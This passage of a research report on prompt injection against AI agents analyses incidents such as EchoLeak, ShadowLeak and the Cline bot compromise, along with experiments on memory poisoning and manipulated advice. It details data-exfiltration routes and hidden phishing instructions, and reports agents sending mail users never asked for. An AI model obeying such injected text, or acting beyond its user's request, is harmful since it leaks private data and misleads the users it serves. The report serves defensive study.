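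The resemblance is closer once an attack has got in. Lawfare's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats attacks on language-model systems as a kind of malware with seven stages, including gaining extra privileges, persisting and spreading to other systems. The Kak worm also persisted and spread. Defenders can work on these later stages without solving the problem of how to stop attacks from getting in when an agent first reads the text.

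### Telling true requests from false ones

Much of the work on prompt injection tries to make models treat outside content as data and ignore instructions in it. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that even an agent that did this well could be fooled. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of its setting. A patient's test results, for example, may go to a doctor but not to an employer. Whether an agent should send an email likewise depends on who is asking and what the user has agreed to.

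An attacker can therefore lie about the context without giving the model any orders. In one of the test emails, a finance department reminds an employee about an expense report and mentions that it has already cleared the employee's assistant to send confirmations. The same authors found in experiments that agents often believe such claims when an attacker forges a message from the user.

Suppose that in one case the finance department really has this arrangement, so the agent should send the confirmation, and in another a fraudster invented it. If the agent can't check the claim and sees the same information in both cases, it must send the confirmation with the same probability *p* in each. It then falls for the fraud with probability *p* and wrongly ignores the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or higher. For example,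 an agent that falls for the fraud only 10% of the time ignores the genuine request 90% of the time.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian first published the paper in May 2026 with an informal version of this argument, that any set of norms would either let some false requests through or block some true ones. They added the proof in a November revision. It is short and correct, but it applies only when a genuine case and a fraudulent one look identical to the agent, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show such pairs exist in every product. An agent could tell the two apart using a digital signature, a company record of standing permissions or a question to the user.

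They reply that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each check covers only some of them. This is plausible for a general assistant that handles a whole inbox, but less convincing for a narrow one. An agent that only confirms appointments could check every request against the calendar, and a false story about finance policy would not help an attacker.

The proof also treats the two errors as equal, though their costs can be very different. Suppose one in 1,000 such requests is fraudulent, a wrongly sent confirmation costs £10,000, and delaying a genuine one costs £1. Always sending would cost an average of £10 per request, and always waiting about £1. If the fraud cost only £100, always sending would average 10p and be the better policy. These figures are invented, but they show that the better policy for a particular action can be clear even when the trade-off is unavoidable.

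The proof applies to people as well as AI. A secretary who couldn't phone the finance department would face the same dilemma, and people do fall for fraudulent invoices. But a secretary can usually phone. An agent that reads the email at three in the morning may have nobody to ask, so it has to wait or decide without the user. Unrequested reading therefore makes it harder to use one of the simplest checks, which is asking someone.

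Limiting the agent's authority avoids part of the problem. If a background run can't send email, a fraudulent request can't make it send one, whatever the agent believes. In the terms of the proof, the developer has set *p* to zero and accepted that genuine requests will go unanswered until the user returns. This is a good trade-off unless the task is urgent. However, the agent can still repeat the fraudster's claim in a summary, and the user may then act on it.

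Keeping all outside instructions away from the agent also has a drawback, because some of them are genuine approvals. In the harmless versions of the test emails, the user has asked the agent to handle confirmations and the sender invites it to reply. An agent that ignored everything in the message about what to do next would fail at the job the user gave it.

### What system design can contain

David C comes to a similar conclusion by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. A badly written website pastes whatever a visitor types as a surname into a query, so a visitor who types SQL instead may be able to read the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so the database never treats what the visitor typed as a command.

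Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text. David C objects that the comparison leads developers to expect an equivalent fix. The two partly agree, since Willison also says that nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection reliably. He distrusts products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

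David C wants developers to use ordinary code to limit what the model can do. He favours the principle, from an online discussion Willison took part in, that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the content it is reading. A stranger can't search the user's mailbox, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. This principle would rule out many current features if applied strictly. An assistant may need old emails to judge whether a new one matters, and a summary of the whole inbox would have to run with the privileges of its least trusted sender.

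He fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010 after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. SQL injection became rare once better defaults spread. People who expect system design to contain prompt injection hope for similar defaults, but these would limit the damage without making the model any harder to fool.

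The best argument for the comparison concerns the model's output. Incoming email has no grammar of safe sentences, but a request to use a tool has a fixed form. A request to send an email, for example, has a recipient, a subject and a body. Ordinary code can refuse any recipient who isn't on a list, however persuasive the incoming email was. Von Hippel and Miyazono, whose work *CBCL* discusses, argue for much the same reason that AI security is a LangSec problem, and they concentrate on structured outputs and tools. Designs such as CaMeL also keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. Code that checks the recipient still can't judge whether the body of the outgoing email is true, or whether the user would want to send it.

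To prove that such a design works, researchers first need a definition of "secure". The traditional one, noninterference, requires that untrusted content have no effect on what the agent does. A useful email assistant can't meet this standard, because it is supposed to respond to email. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with a hypothetical copy that has the same plan and controls, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the copy wouldn't also leak. Dongol used proof-checking software to prove or refute this property for agents with several kinds of protection, including approvals and limits on how much they can do.

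This standard is more useful than noninterference because it separates the harm that prompt injection adds from the harm built into the task. But an agent can meet it and still leak data, as long as a version of the agent that obeyed only its user would leak the same data. The proof therefore doesn't protect a company that gives its agent a careless plan.

Evidence from testing is less definite. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty (2026) reports results consistent with the idea that fixed controls outside the model are harder to beat than attempts to detect attacks, but says they don't establish it. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed the defences and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay. Many real tasks depend on what the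 agent reads along the way, so a developer can't fix every step in advance.

Some supporters of system design accept that it won't settle every case. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) recommends simple rules wherever they are enough, such as blocking outside instructions or asking the user to confirm. But it gives the example of a developer who tells an agent to do "whatever is needed to reproduce" a bug, in a company that forbids running untrusted code from the internet without explicit approval. If the bug report includes a script to run, it is unclear whether the developer's words count as approval. Human programmers get this wrong too, and the agent can't determine whether it has approval by examining the script more carefully.

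## Disclosed flaws and real attacks in deployed AI assistants

Researchers have shown several times that a single email can make a popular assistant leak private data. In the best-known cases, the assistant read the email while answering a question about something else. The clearest real incident involved a bot that read and sorted bug reports as they arrived, without anyone asking it to.

### Emails that an ordinary question brought in

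Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, answers a question by first searching what the user can access, including email, stored files and Teams chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described how an outsider could exploit this search by sending an email that the user did not have to open. When the user later asked Copilot about a topic the email seemed to cover, Copilot fetched the email along with internal material. Instructions in the email made the model put sensitive information into the web address of a picture in its answer. The user's browser loaded the picture automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. The researchers had to get past four of Microsoft's protections.

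Copilot could read on the user's behalf, and anything in its context window could leak, including earlier parts of the conversation and files it had just fetched. The leak did not require the power to send mail or run programs. Ravia compares the email to an unprivileged program that gets a privileged program to open files for it, much like Hardy's confused deputy.

According to Willison (2025), Ravia's team, Aim Labs, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and the fix was out by 11 June. Ravia wrote that Microsoft had confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it could look for attacks more easily than Google could with Stagefright, though Ravia doesn't explain how Microsoft checked. He knew of no setting that would have protected a company. The user still had to ask something that made the search pick out the email, so Ravia's claim that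 the attack did not depend on what the user did is a little too strong. In his tests, questions on various topics did this, but he gave no success rate.

Cato Networks bought Aim Security, the parent of Aim Labs, in September 2025, and the same team went back to Copilot a year after EchoLeak. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click ways to steal data from it. Each began with an unread email that Copilot fetched while answering an ordinary work question. They differed in how the data got out:

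- Copilot put the data in a picture's address again, and this time Microsoft's Bing servers fetched the picture and passed the data on.
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in it. Microsoft's background processing of stored files then followed the link.
- Copilot ran code in a sandbox that was supposed to have no network access, but the researchers found a way to send data out of it.

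In the second route, Microsoft's servers processed a file that nobody had opened, as Google Desktop did when it indexed the Metafile picture. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email") that in tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended. A user who noticed something odd in Copilot's answer might have closed the chat and still lost the data.

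Microsoft's documentation promised that no network traffic could enter or leave the code sandbox. Cato reported a flaw in the sandbox, along with the file and Bing routes, to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft rated the sandbox flaw Critical and fixed it first, on 17 September. It fixed the file route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). The Bing route therefore stayed open for about three months or more after Microsoft knew of it. Cato knew of no customers who had been attacked.

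Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The fixes seem to follow a pattern in which Copilot gained abilities, such as creating files and running code, that gave data new ways out, and Microsoft closed these exits after researchers reported them. Closing an exit helps, but an attacker can still use any that Microsoft has missed. Finding exits is also getting easier. Antipov reports that Cato used AI agents, supervised by its researchers, to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt.

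### ShadowLeak and the meaning of zero-click

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a similar attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour gathering material and writing a report, and that users could connect to their Gmail. Radware's test email looked like a routine message about a company restructuring but contained instructions for the agent, which an attacker could hide from human readers. When the user asked for research on that day's emails about a new employee, the agent also read the hostile email, found the employee's name and address in a genuine message, and sent them to Radware's server.

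Radware called the attack zero-click and wrote that it needed "no user action". The label is fair, but the attack took effect only after the user asked for research on their mail. The case counts as incidental reading, though it is close to requested reading because the user had asked about the day's emails as a group and the hostile one was among them.

Unlike Copilot in EchoLeak, the agent could open web addresses itself, so the data left from OpenAI's servers without passing through the user's browser. Neither the user nor an employer monitoring its own network would have seen the data leave. Radware recommends monitoring whether the agent's actions still match the user's request. That might have caught this attack, since sending an employee's address to an unknown website has little to do with writing a summary.

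Radware's first attempts failed because the agent recognised them as malicious. The final version of its attack worked in every test, but Radware did not say in its report how many tests it ran. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Radware mentioned no real attacks. It later found a way around the fix, and OpenAI blocked that method in December 2025.

### A bug report that reached a release system

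Cline is a popular open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a bot to their GitHub repository to give each new bug report a first response and "reduce maintainer burden" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). The bot used Anthropic's Claude and could run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by filing a report.

The bot's permissions looked modest. It could read the project's public code and write to its list of bug reports. But GitHub lets automated jobs in a repository share a cache, a store of files that later jobs can reuse. Someone who took over the bot could tamper with the cached files that Cline's nightly release job would load, and that job held the keys for publishing new versions. *Postmortem* (skybrian, 2026) quotes Cline's own explanation of this link. A developer who checked only the bot's permissions would have missed that it gave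 an attacker a route to the release job.

A security researcher, Adnan Khan, found the problem and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. He followed up twice that month and again on 7 February but got no answer. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes. Cline then replaced its publishing keys but deleted the wrong one for npm, the service developers use to install its command-line tool, so the exposed key still worked.

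On 17 February, someone used the key to publish an altered version of the tool. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, the personal agent framework, without asking for it. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) records that nothing else in the package had changed. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and has since stopped relying on a stored key to publish.

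The attacker's identity is less certain. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used public GitHub records to trace the theft to a bug report filed on 28 January, 12 days before Khan published. An unknown person had apparently found Khan's public test copy of the project and reused his method. Bargury thinks this person was probably a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw, partly because the package installed harmless software. This fits the evidence, though a malicious attacker might also have started with a harmless test. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* states only that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the bot.

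The bug report's author closed it after about five minutes and changed its title to "user error". A maintainer who checked new reports every morning would have seen only the closed report with its new title, but the bot had read the original when it arrived.

The attack did real but limited harm. The package was downloaded about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The number of developer machines affected may be lower than the title suggests, because one developer may download a package several times, and automated build systems download packages too. The download figure is plausible, since the tool had about 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in an average eight hours. Cline found no evidence that anyone's data had been exposed.

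Cline's official notice rated the incident low in severity because of what the altered package did. Bargury thought it was "as high as it gets" because of what the attacker could have made the package do. Bargury's measure is more useful for judging the risk of such bots, since a criminal with the same key could have sent password-stealing software to thousands of programmers.

Other projects had made the same kind of mistake. In December 2025, the security company Aikido described how attackers could take over AI agents in automated GitHub jobs through text in bug reports and code proposals. Aikido found this flaw at at least five of the 500 largest US companies. Google had it in the repository for its Gemini coding tool and fixed it within four days. GitLost exploited a different kind of excess permission, which let GitHub's agent read private repositories that the person filing the bug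 report could not.

Some attacks fail. In February 2026, the security company StepSecurity described an automated account that was attacking GitHub projects through their build scripts. In one project, it changed the instruction file for a Claude agent that reviewed proposed code. Claude recognised the change as an attack and refused to follow the altered instructions. The same account succeeded elsewhere against ordinary scripts.

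### Links that chat apps open by themselves

Many people use agents through chat apps such as Slack, Telegram and Teams. When someone posts a link, the app often fetches the page to show a title and picture below the message. If a hostile message causes an agent to post a link with private data in its address, fetching the page sends that data to the website's owner. This happens even if the user notices that the link looks strange and never clicks it.

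In June 2025, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported this problem in a connector that Anthropic had published for linking AI models to Slack. Anthropic had already stopped maintaining the connector and did not plan to fix it. In February 2026, the security company PromptArmor found the same weakness in several combinations of agent and chat app. OpenClaw on Telegram was exposed in its default setup, while some other combinations, including Claude's Slack app, were not. Neither report described a real attack.

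Here the automatic step comes at the end of the attack. The agent might have read the hostile text because a user asked it to, or because it reads every message in a channel. Either way, the link preview sends the data out without anyone clicking. Turning off previews for messages an agent posts is a simple remedy, which prompt injection itself lacks. People can still open the links, and they lose only a small preview image.

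### Ordinary parser bugs in AI services

When a customer uploads a file to an AI service, software extracts the text from a PDF or decodes some of a video's frames before a model processes them. Attackers can exploit bugs in this software without fooling a model, as with the Pixel 9's audio decoder.

Apache Tika is an open-source program that extracts text from more than a thousand types of file. Search engines have used it for years, and developers now use it to prepare documents for AI models. In August 2025, its maintainers announced a flaw in how it handled PDFs with a certain kind of form. The form could refer to another file or web address, and Tika would follow the reference. A hostile PDF could therefore make a server running Tika reveal its files or contact systems inside the company's network.

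The first fix left some users vulnerable. In December 2025, the maintainers explained that the faulty code was in Tika's core, so updating only the PDF component did not remove it. Tika is written in Java, a memory-safe language, but memory safety didn't prevent attacks that exploited a feature of the form's format. A sandbox without access to the network or the server's files would have prevented most of the harm, and extracting text from a PDF requires neither.

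Unstructured, another library that prepares documents for AI, had a flaw in how it saved email attachments. The library could process a saved Outlook message and write its attachments to a temporary folder. An attacker could name an attachment so that the library wrote it elsewhere on the server, which can be enough to take over the server. The maintainers have fixed the flaw.

vLLM is open-source software that companies use to run language models on their own servers. In February 2026, its developers disclosed a flaw that could let an outsider run code on servers whose models accepted video. One bug revealed where data was stored in the server's memory, and another was a memory-safety bug in a decoder for JPEG 2000, an uncommon picture format. The first bug mattered because random placement of data in memory is a strong protection, as Project Zero found on the Pixel 9.

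An attacker might not have been able to carry out the vLLM attack by email, because the server returned the error message containing the memory location to whoever had made the request. If an agent passed on a stranger's video, that message would normally go to the agent, not the stranger. A company that let the public send requests to its model was in more danger than one whose agent only read mail.

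None of these three announcements reported attacks. They matter mainly because the old remedies, such as sandboxing the parser and disabling rare formats, are well suited to the disclosed flaws.

| Case | What started the reading | What the software could reach | Possible or actual result | Fixed | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | A question to Copilot | The user's mail, files and chats | Data theft | By June 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
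| ReLeak | A question to Copilot | The same, plus file creation and a code sandbox | Data theft by three routes | September to November 2026 | None known to Cato |
| ShadowLeak | A request for research on the day's mail | Gmail and the web | Data theft | August 2025 | None reported |
| Cline's bot | A new bug report | Commands and, indirectly, publishing keys | Unwanted software in a real release | Bot removed 9 February 2026, key revoked 17 February | Yes |
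| Link previews | Depends on how the agent is set up | Whatever the agent can see | Data theft | Previews can be turned off | None reported |
| Tika | Any hostile PDF the service processes | The server's files and network | File theft or contact with internal systems | August 2025, extended that December | None reported |
| vLLM | A request containing video | The model server | Control of the server | Early 2026 | None reported |

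The only case in the table with a known real attack, Cline's bot, involved unrequested reading. This alone doesn't show that unrequested reading is more dangerous, because the bot also had the authority to do the most harm and its developers had ignored a warning.

### What attackers put in real emails

Attackers have hidden instructions for AI in ordinary criminal emails since at least 2025. Most of the examples that security companies have published targeted spam filters rather than assistants. One email, sent on 6 September 2025, was disguised as a Booking.com invoice and contained invisible text instructing any language model to classify the message as harmless, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*.

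Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in June, in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, that almost all the prompt injections their company saw in real emails were meant to sway AI security tools. The company, Sublime Security, sells email protection. It has also found attackers copying text from a legitimate newsletter into a phishing email to make it look more innocent to a filter. Sublime's product still flagged that email because of other signs, such as its suspicious links.

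Attackers have good reason to start with filters. Many companies have one, and it reads every message on arrival, so the attacker doesn't have to guess what a user will ask. But a filter usually has little authority. If the attack works, a phishing email reaches someone's inbox, and that person still has to fall for it.

On 22 October 2026, Sublime saw emails that sent financial controllers fake invoices for around $88,000, along with a forged conversation in which the company's boss appeared to approve the payment. According to Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, the emails also contained an invisible instruction asking an AI agent to forward the message and its invoice to what looked like the accounts payable address at the same company.

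The instruction may have been more dangerous because it was modest. An email agent might forward invoices to accounts payable every day. A rule against emailing outsiders would not have stopped the agent from forwarding this one, because the address was inside the company. The payments team would then have received the invoice from a colleague's mailbox, making it look more trustworthy.

Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the attack and advised reporting it. The tests covered only how models described the email, so we can't tell from them how often an agent with permission to forward mail would have forwarded it. Trent reports no payment and no case of an agent forwarding one of the invoices.

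Barracuda, another email security company, published a similar finding on 7 October about a campaign that combined a password-protected attachment for the human reader with hidden instructions for the reader's assistant. If the person overlooked the email, the assistant might present it as legitimate or urgent in a summary. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake urgent task to change a supplier's bank details.

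An assistant that only writes summaries could still help an attacker commit this kind of fraud. People may be suspicious of a stranger's email but trust a to-do list from their own assistant. An automatic summary can also draw attention to a message the user would have ignored.

Few large counts of real attacks exist, and they measure attempts, whether or not the attacks succeeded. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, often behind a button offering an AI summary. Over 60 days, it found that 31 companies had used about 50 different prompts to try to make assistants remember them as trusted sources. These were ordinary businesses trying to promote themselves, and the links worked only if someone clicked. Microsoft did not establish how often the prompts changed an assistant's later advice.

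### Why the public record is hard to read

None of the email reports from Sublime, Barracuda or SC Media describes a loss caused by an assistant that followed hidden instructions. Fraudsters can easily add invisible text to an invoice, so its presence doesn't show that it works. They may only be copying a technique they read about in the news. The Cline incident is much better evidence, because someone published the altered package and people installed it. Even there, the link between the bug report and the stolen key depends largely on Bargury's reconstruction.

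Most of the reports come from companies that sell protection. Ravia recommends his company's product in his article, and Radware invites readers to try one that is still in testing. The flaws were real, since Microsoft and OpenAI fixed them, but the companies' commercial interest affects which findings the public hears about. A company has more reason to announce that it broke Copilot than that it spent a month failing to break something else. Radware's description of its failed attempts is useful partly because such descriptions are uncommon. Researchers also prefer to study famous products, so the many reports about Copilot don't show that it is less safe than a smaller assistant nobody has examined.

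The makers of the assistants have the opposite incentive. They would like to say that no customer was harmed, and often only they can check whether that is true. An attack like ShadowLeak leaves no trace on the victim's computer, and an EchoLeak victim would have seen at most a slightly odd answer.

Field counts probably overrepresent clumsy attacks as well. Security companies can search for invisible text or strange characters, and that is largely what they have found. The EchoLeak email read like normal office correspondence, so a scanner would have had much less to detect. If criminals were sending emails like that, Sublime and Barracuda might miss them and still report mostly white text on a white background. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI could produce a better measure by counting how often their assistants tried to send private data to an address that first appeared in a stranger's message,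 but none regularly publishes such a figure.

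## Experiments on how unrequested content changes what agents do

Field reports show that a stranger's text can steer a deployed agent, but not how likely this is. To measure that, researchers have to choose what an agent reads, record what it does next, and repeat the test many times. Zhang and colleagues did this for background reading, using ordinary false claims with no hidden instructions. The claims often changed the advice that agents later gave their users.

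### False posts that agents read in the background

Zhang and colleagues wanted a source that agents check on their own, and chose Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. False posts on the live site would have reached other people's agents, so the researchers built a private copy, MissClaw, from Moltbook's open-source code.

The experiment used five OpenClaw agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The agents had the same tools and differed only in persona, a character description that the owner writes in a settings file. The personas were Bold, Cheerful, Curious, Wise and Skeptical.

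The experiment used nine false posts, three on each of three topics. The software posts recommended versions of real packages that had publicly known security holes. Each finance post promoted one of two invented cryptocurrency services and omitted its weakness. The academic posts cited papers that don't exist, with plausible authors and venues. An agent read one post during a heartbeat, and then its user asked a related question in the same conversation, such as which version to install. The researchers counted the agent as misled if it recommended the bad option without mentioning the risk, or treated the fake paper as real. Haiku 4.5 also judged the responses, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

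The posts misled agents most often when they appeared to come from a community moderator and every comment agreed with them. Under those conditions, the Bold persona gave the bad advice in 61% of runs and the Skeptical persona in 17%. The 61% in the study's summary is therefore the highest rate among the five personas, whose average was 47%.

The comments mattered more than the author's rank. If at least one comment expressed doubt, the effect dropped sharply, even for a moderator's post. Posts from ordinary accounts still misled many agents when all the comments agreed with them. This favours attackers, because anyone can open several accounts and use them to endorse their own post. Emails don't have comments, so it isn't clear how much of this applies to an inbox. The nearest equivalent might be several messages that support the same claim.

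Giving the agents web search barely helped, partly because they could decide not to search. The average fell from 47% to 44%. On finance questions, Bold did worse with search, giving the bad advice in 92% of runs instead of 67%. That difference could be chance, since each group appears to have had 12 runs. The finance questions were also a hard test of search, because the researchers made up the services and nobody had written about them.

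### What the agents remembered

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the false claim would get into the agent's long-term memory, where it could outlast the conversation. The agent read the forum post in the background and did unrelated tasks. The user then asked it to save what it had learned, in words that ranged from a casual hint to an explicit request to review the whole session. Finally, the researchers started a new session and asked the related question without mentioning the forum.

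In a third, more realistic experiment, the agent browsed a community with 20 posts, only one of them false, while harmless new posts kept arriving. OpenClaw also trimmed older material from the context window, as it does by default. The table gives the results of both experiments for agents without web search.

| What the user said about saving | One post: agent saved the claim | One post: agent gave bad advice later | One in 20: agent saved the claim | One in 20: agent gave bad advice later |
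|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Explicit request to review the session | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

When the user didn't ask for anything to be saved, the agents saved none of the false claims and gave none of the bad advice in the new session. This row also serves as a control for the other rows, where the saved notes very probably caused the mistakes.

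None of the requests mentioned the false post. The user asked the agent to keep whatever was useful, and the agent decided that the post was useful. Even the hint to "jot down anything interesting from today" led the agent to save it in about a quarter of the runs with one post.

The zeros may not hold for agents that save notes by themselves. In some OpenClaw setups, a model decides what to keep before the software compresses a long conversation, and a related framework, CoPaw, writes memories more readily. The experiments varied what the user said but didn't test how results change when the software saves more readily.

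Web search helped more in a new session than in the original conversation. After the strongest request, it cut the rate of bad advice from 76% to 42%. It helped most with finance, where the rate fell from 73% to 20%, and least with software, where 60% of the answers were still bad. Perhaps the agents were more willing to doubt a short note than a whole thread of people agreeing, but the researchers didn't test that.

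Mixing the false post with 19 others cut the highest rate of bad advice from 76% to 18%. The 18% is probably the better starting point for someone designing an inbox agent, since real agents read hostile items among many harmless ones. But it is a rough figure. Judging by the percentages, each row seems to cover 45 runs, which would make 18% just eight runs, and the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. The rates even drop from the polite request to the direct instruction, probably because of noise. An attacker could also plant more than one post in 20.

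All of these results come from one small model and the version of OpenClaw released on 24 January 2026. In February, developers proposed a change that removed heartbeats from the conversation record when there was nothing to report, and OpenClaw has since replaced the heartbeat altogether. Zhang and colleagues argue that the danger remains as long as background reading and conversation share a session. They suggest running the two in separate sessions and recording where each memory came from, but they tested neither.

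### When the user asked only for a summary

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether an email could get an assistant to send a message that its user hadn't asked for. This harm is more direct than that of bad advice, which does harm only if someone follows it.

Researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two emails in each pair identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the assistant already had authority to act, for example under company policy. In the other, it made an ordinary request and sometimes added that a reply from the assistant would be fine. The user either told the assistant to reply or, on the way into a meeting, asked only for a summary of what was pending.

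| Model | Sent mail when asked for a summary, ordinary request | Sent mail when asked for a summary, claimed authority | Sent mail when asked to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 54% | Over 97% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85% | 88% | Over 99% |

The false claim of authority made a difference of only a few points. The bigger problem was that Llama, an open model from Meta, sent mail in about half the cases where the user wanted only a summary. SecAlign, a version of Llama that Meta trained to resist prompt injection, did much worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training covered obvious injected commands but not instructions that allow an action only in some circumstances.

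SecAlign did resist obvious injections. The same researchers gave both models 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier public challenge, and neither model sent an email. In this test, the researchers also told the models to flag anything suspicious, so the wording of the emails may not explain the whole contrast. Llama flagged 90% of the injections and SecAlign 55%. SecAlign's lower rate is a drawback for background reading, where a warning in the morning may be the only way the user learns of an attempted attack.

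Stronger models did far better on these emails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent mail in 0.67% of a sample of 150, which is one email.

The researchers also tested whether two Meta classifiers that scan text for injections, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could tell the emails that claimed authority from the ones that didn't. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen email that claims authority as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

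These classifiers look for typical injection language, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, and neither kind of email contained any. A better classifier would have struggled too, because whether the assistant may reply depends on what the user has agreed to, and the classifier receives only the email. The test was therefore nearly impossible by design. The scores are little evidence of how well the classifiers catch crude attacks, but they do show that a filter on incoming mail can't determine whether the assistant has permission to reply.

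In another experiment, the user gave an agent a limited job, and someone then asked the agent for something outside it. Agents complied less often when they had seen what the user normally allows. With no earlier requests to go by, three leading models of early 2026 complied in 30% to 36% of cases. After handling between one and ten legitimate requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 7% of cases, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 in about 24%. This is a drawback of running each background check in a fresh session, because the agent would start without that history.

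Stating the limit outright worked better for some models. The researchers wrote 100 email threads, with no attacker involved, in which a colleague asked for both an internal task that the user had authorised and a message to an outsider that the user had not. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. In these cases, the agents treated permission for the internal task as permission for both. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 never sent one, and GPT-5.2 sent one in 12% of cases.

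### Advice that serves the sender

An agent that can't send anything may still persuade its user. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied proactive agents, which make suggestions without being asked each time. In their scenario, a company knows nothing about the user and controls only the text attached to its own product. It uses that text to instruct the agent to favour the product, connect it to what the agent knows about the user's circumstances, and offer help with the next step.

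The user had to choose among three products, all of which met the user's basic requirements. The company's product was sometimes the best, sometimes about as good as the others, and sometimes worse and more expensive. GPT-5 played the assistant, and six language model setups, including GPT-5, played the user. For each simulated user, the researchers ran 144 cases in each of three test environments, once with neutral product text and once with the manipulated text.

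The manipulated text raised the share of users who chose the company's product in every combination of environment and user. The average share rose from 10% to 87% in the first environment, from 16% to 63% in the second and from 27% to 61% in the third.

Most of the effect depended on the personal connection. In the first environment, GPT-5, acting as the user, chose the product 12% of the time after neutral text and 44% of the time when the text contained only an instruction to promote it. Adding the connection to the user's circumstances raised this to 80%. Adding offers of help instead lowered it to 34%, though all three together reached 88%. Longer sales pitches made little difference. When the researchers replayed 43 of the agent's proposals at about twice the length, acceptance rose only from 56% to 60%. The simulated users rejected every proposal that got their requirements wrong.

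The comparison probably makes the attack look more effective than it is. In the first environment, the agent hardly ever used the user's private notes when the product text was neutral, so the company's product was competing against proposals that were barely personalized. The attack gained least in the third environment, where the agent already drew on what it knew about the user. An assistant that explained how every product suited the user might be harder to exploit.

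It is also hard to know what real people would have done. A language model playing a customer reads the whole pitch and has no experience of regretting a purchase. Real people may be more suspicious, or too busy to check. Wang and colleagues say their rates aren't estimates of human behaviour. The finding that a correct personal reason persuades better than a long pitch seems more likely to hold for real people than the 87% figure.

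They also ran 25 tasks in which a simulated user could object over several turns, for example to taking on unpaid work. With the attack, the agent supported the company's goal at least once in 92% of conversations, up from 32%. Users gave full approval in only six tasks (24%), up from two (8%).

### How much the model matters

The largest of these experiments is the contest that OpenClaw cites for its figures of 0.5% and 8.5%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the same inbox and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would see a normal summary and miss the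 deadline.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

How often attacks succeeded seemed to depend more on who had trained the model than on how capable it was. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded against them at very different rates. Attacks worked more often on agents that called tools (4.8% of attempts) than on agents that operated a screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

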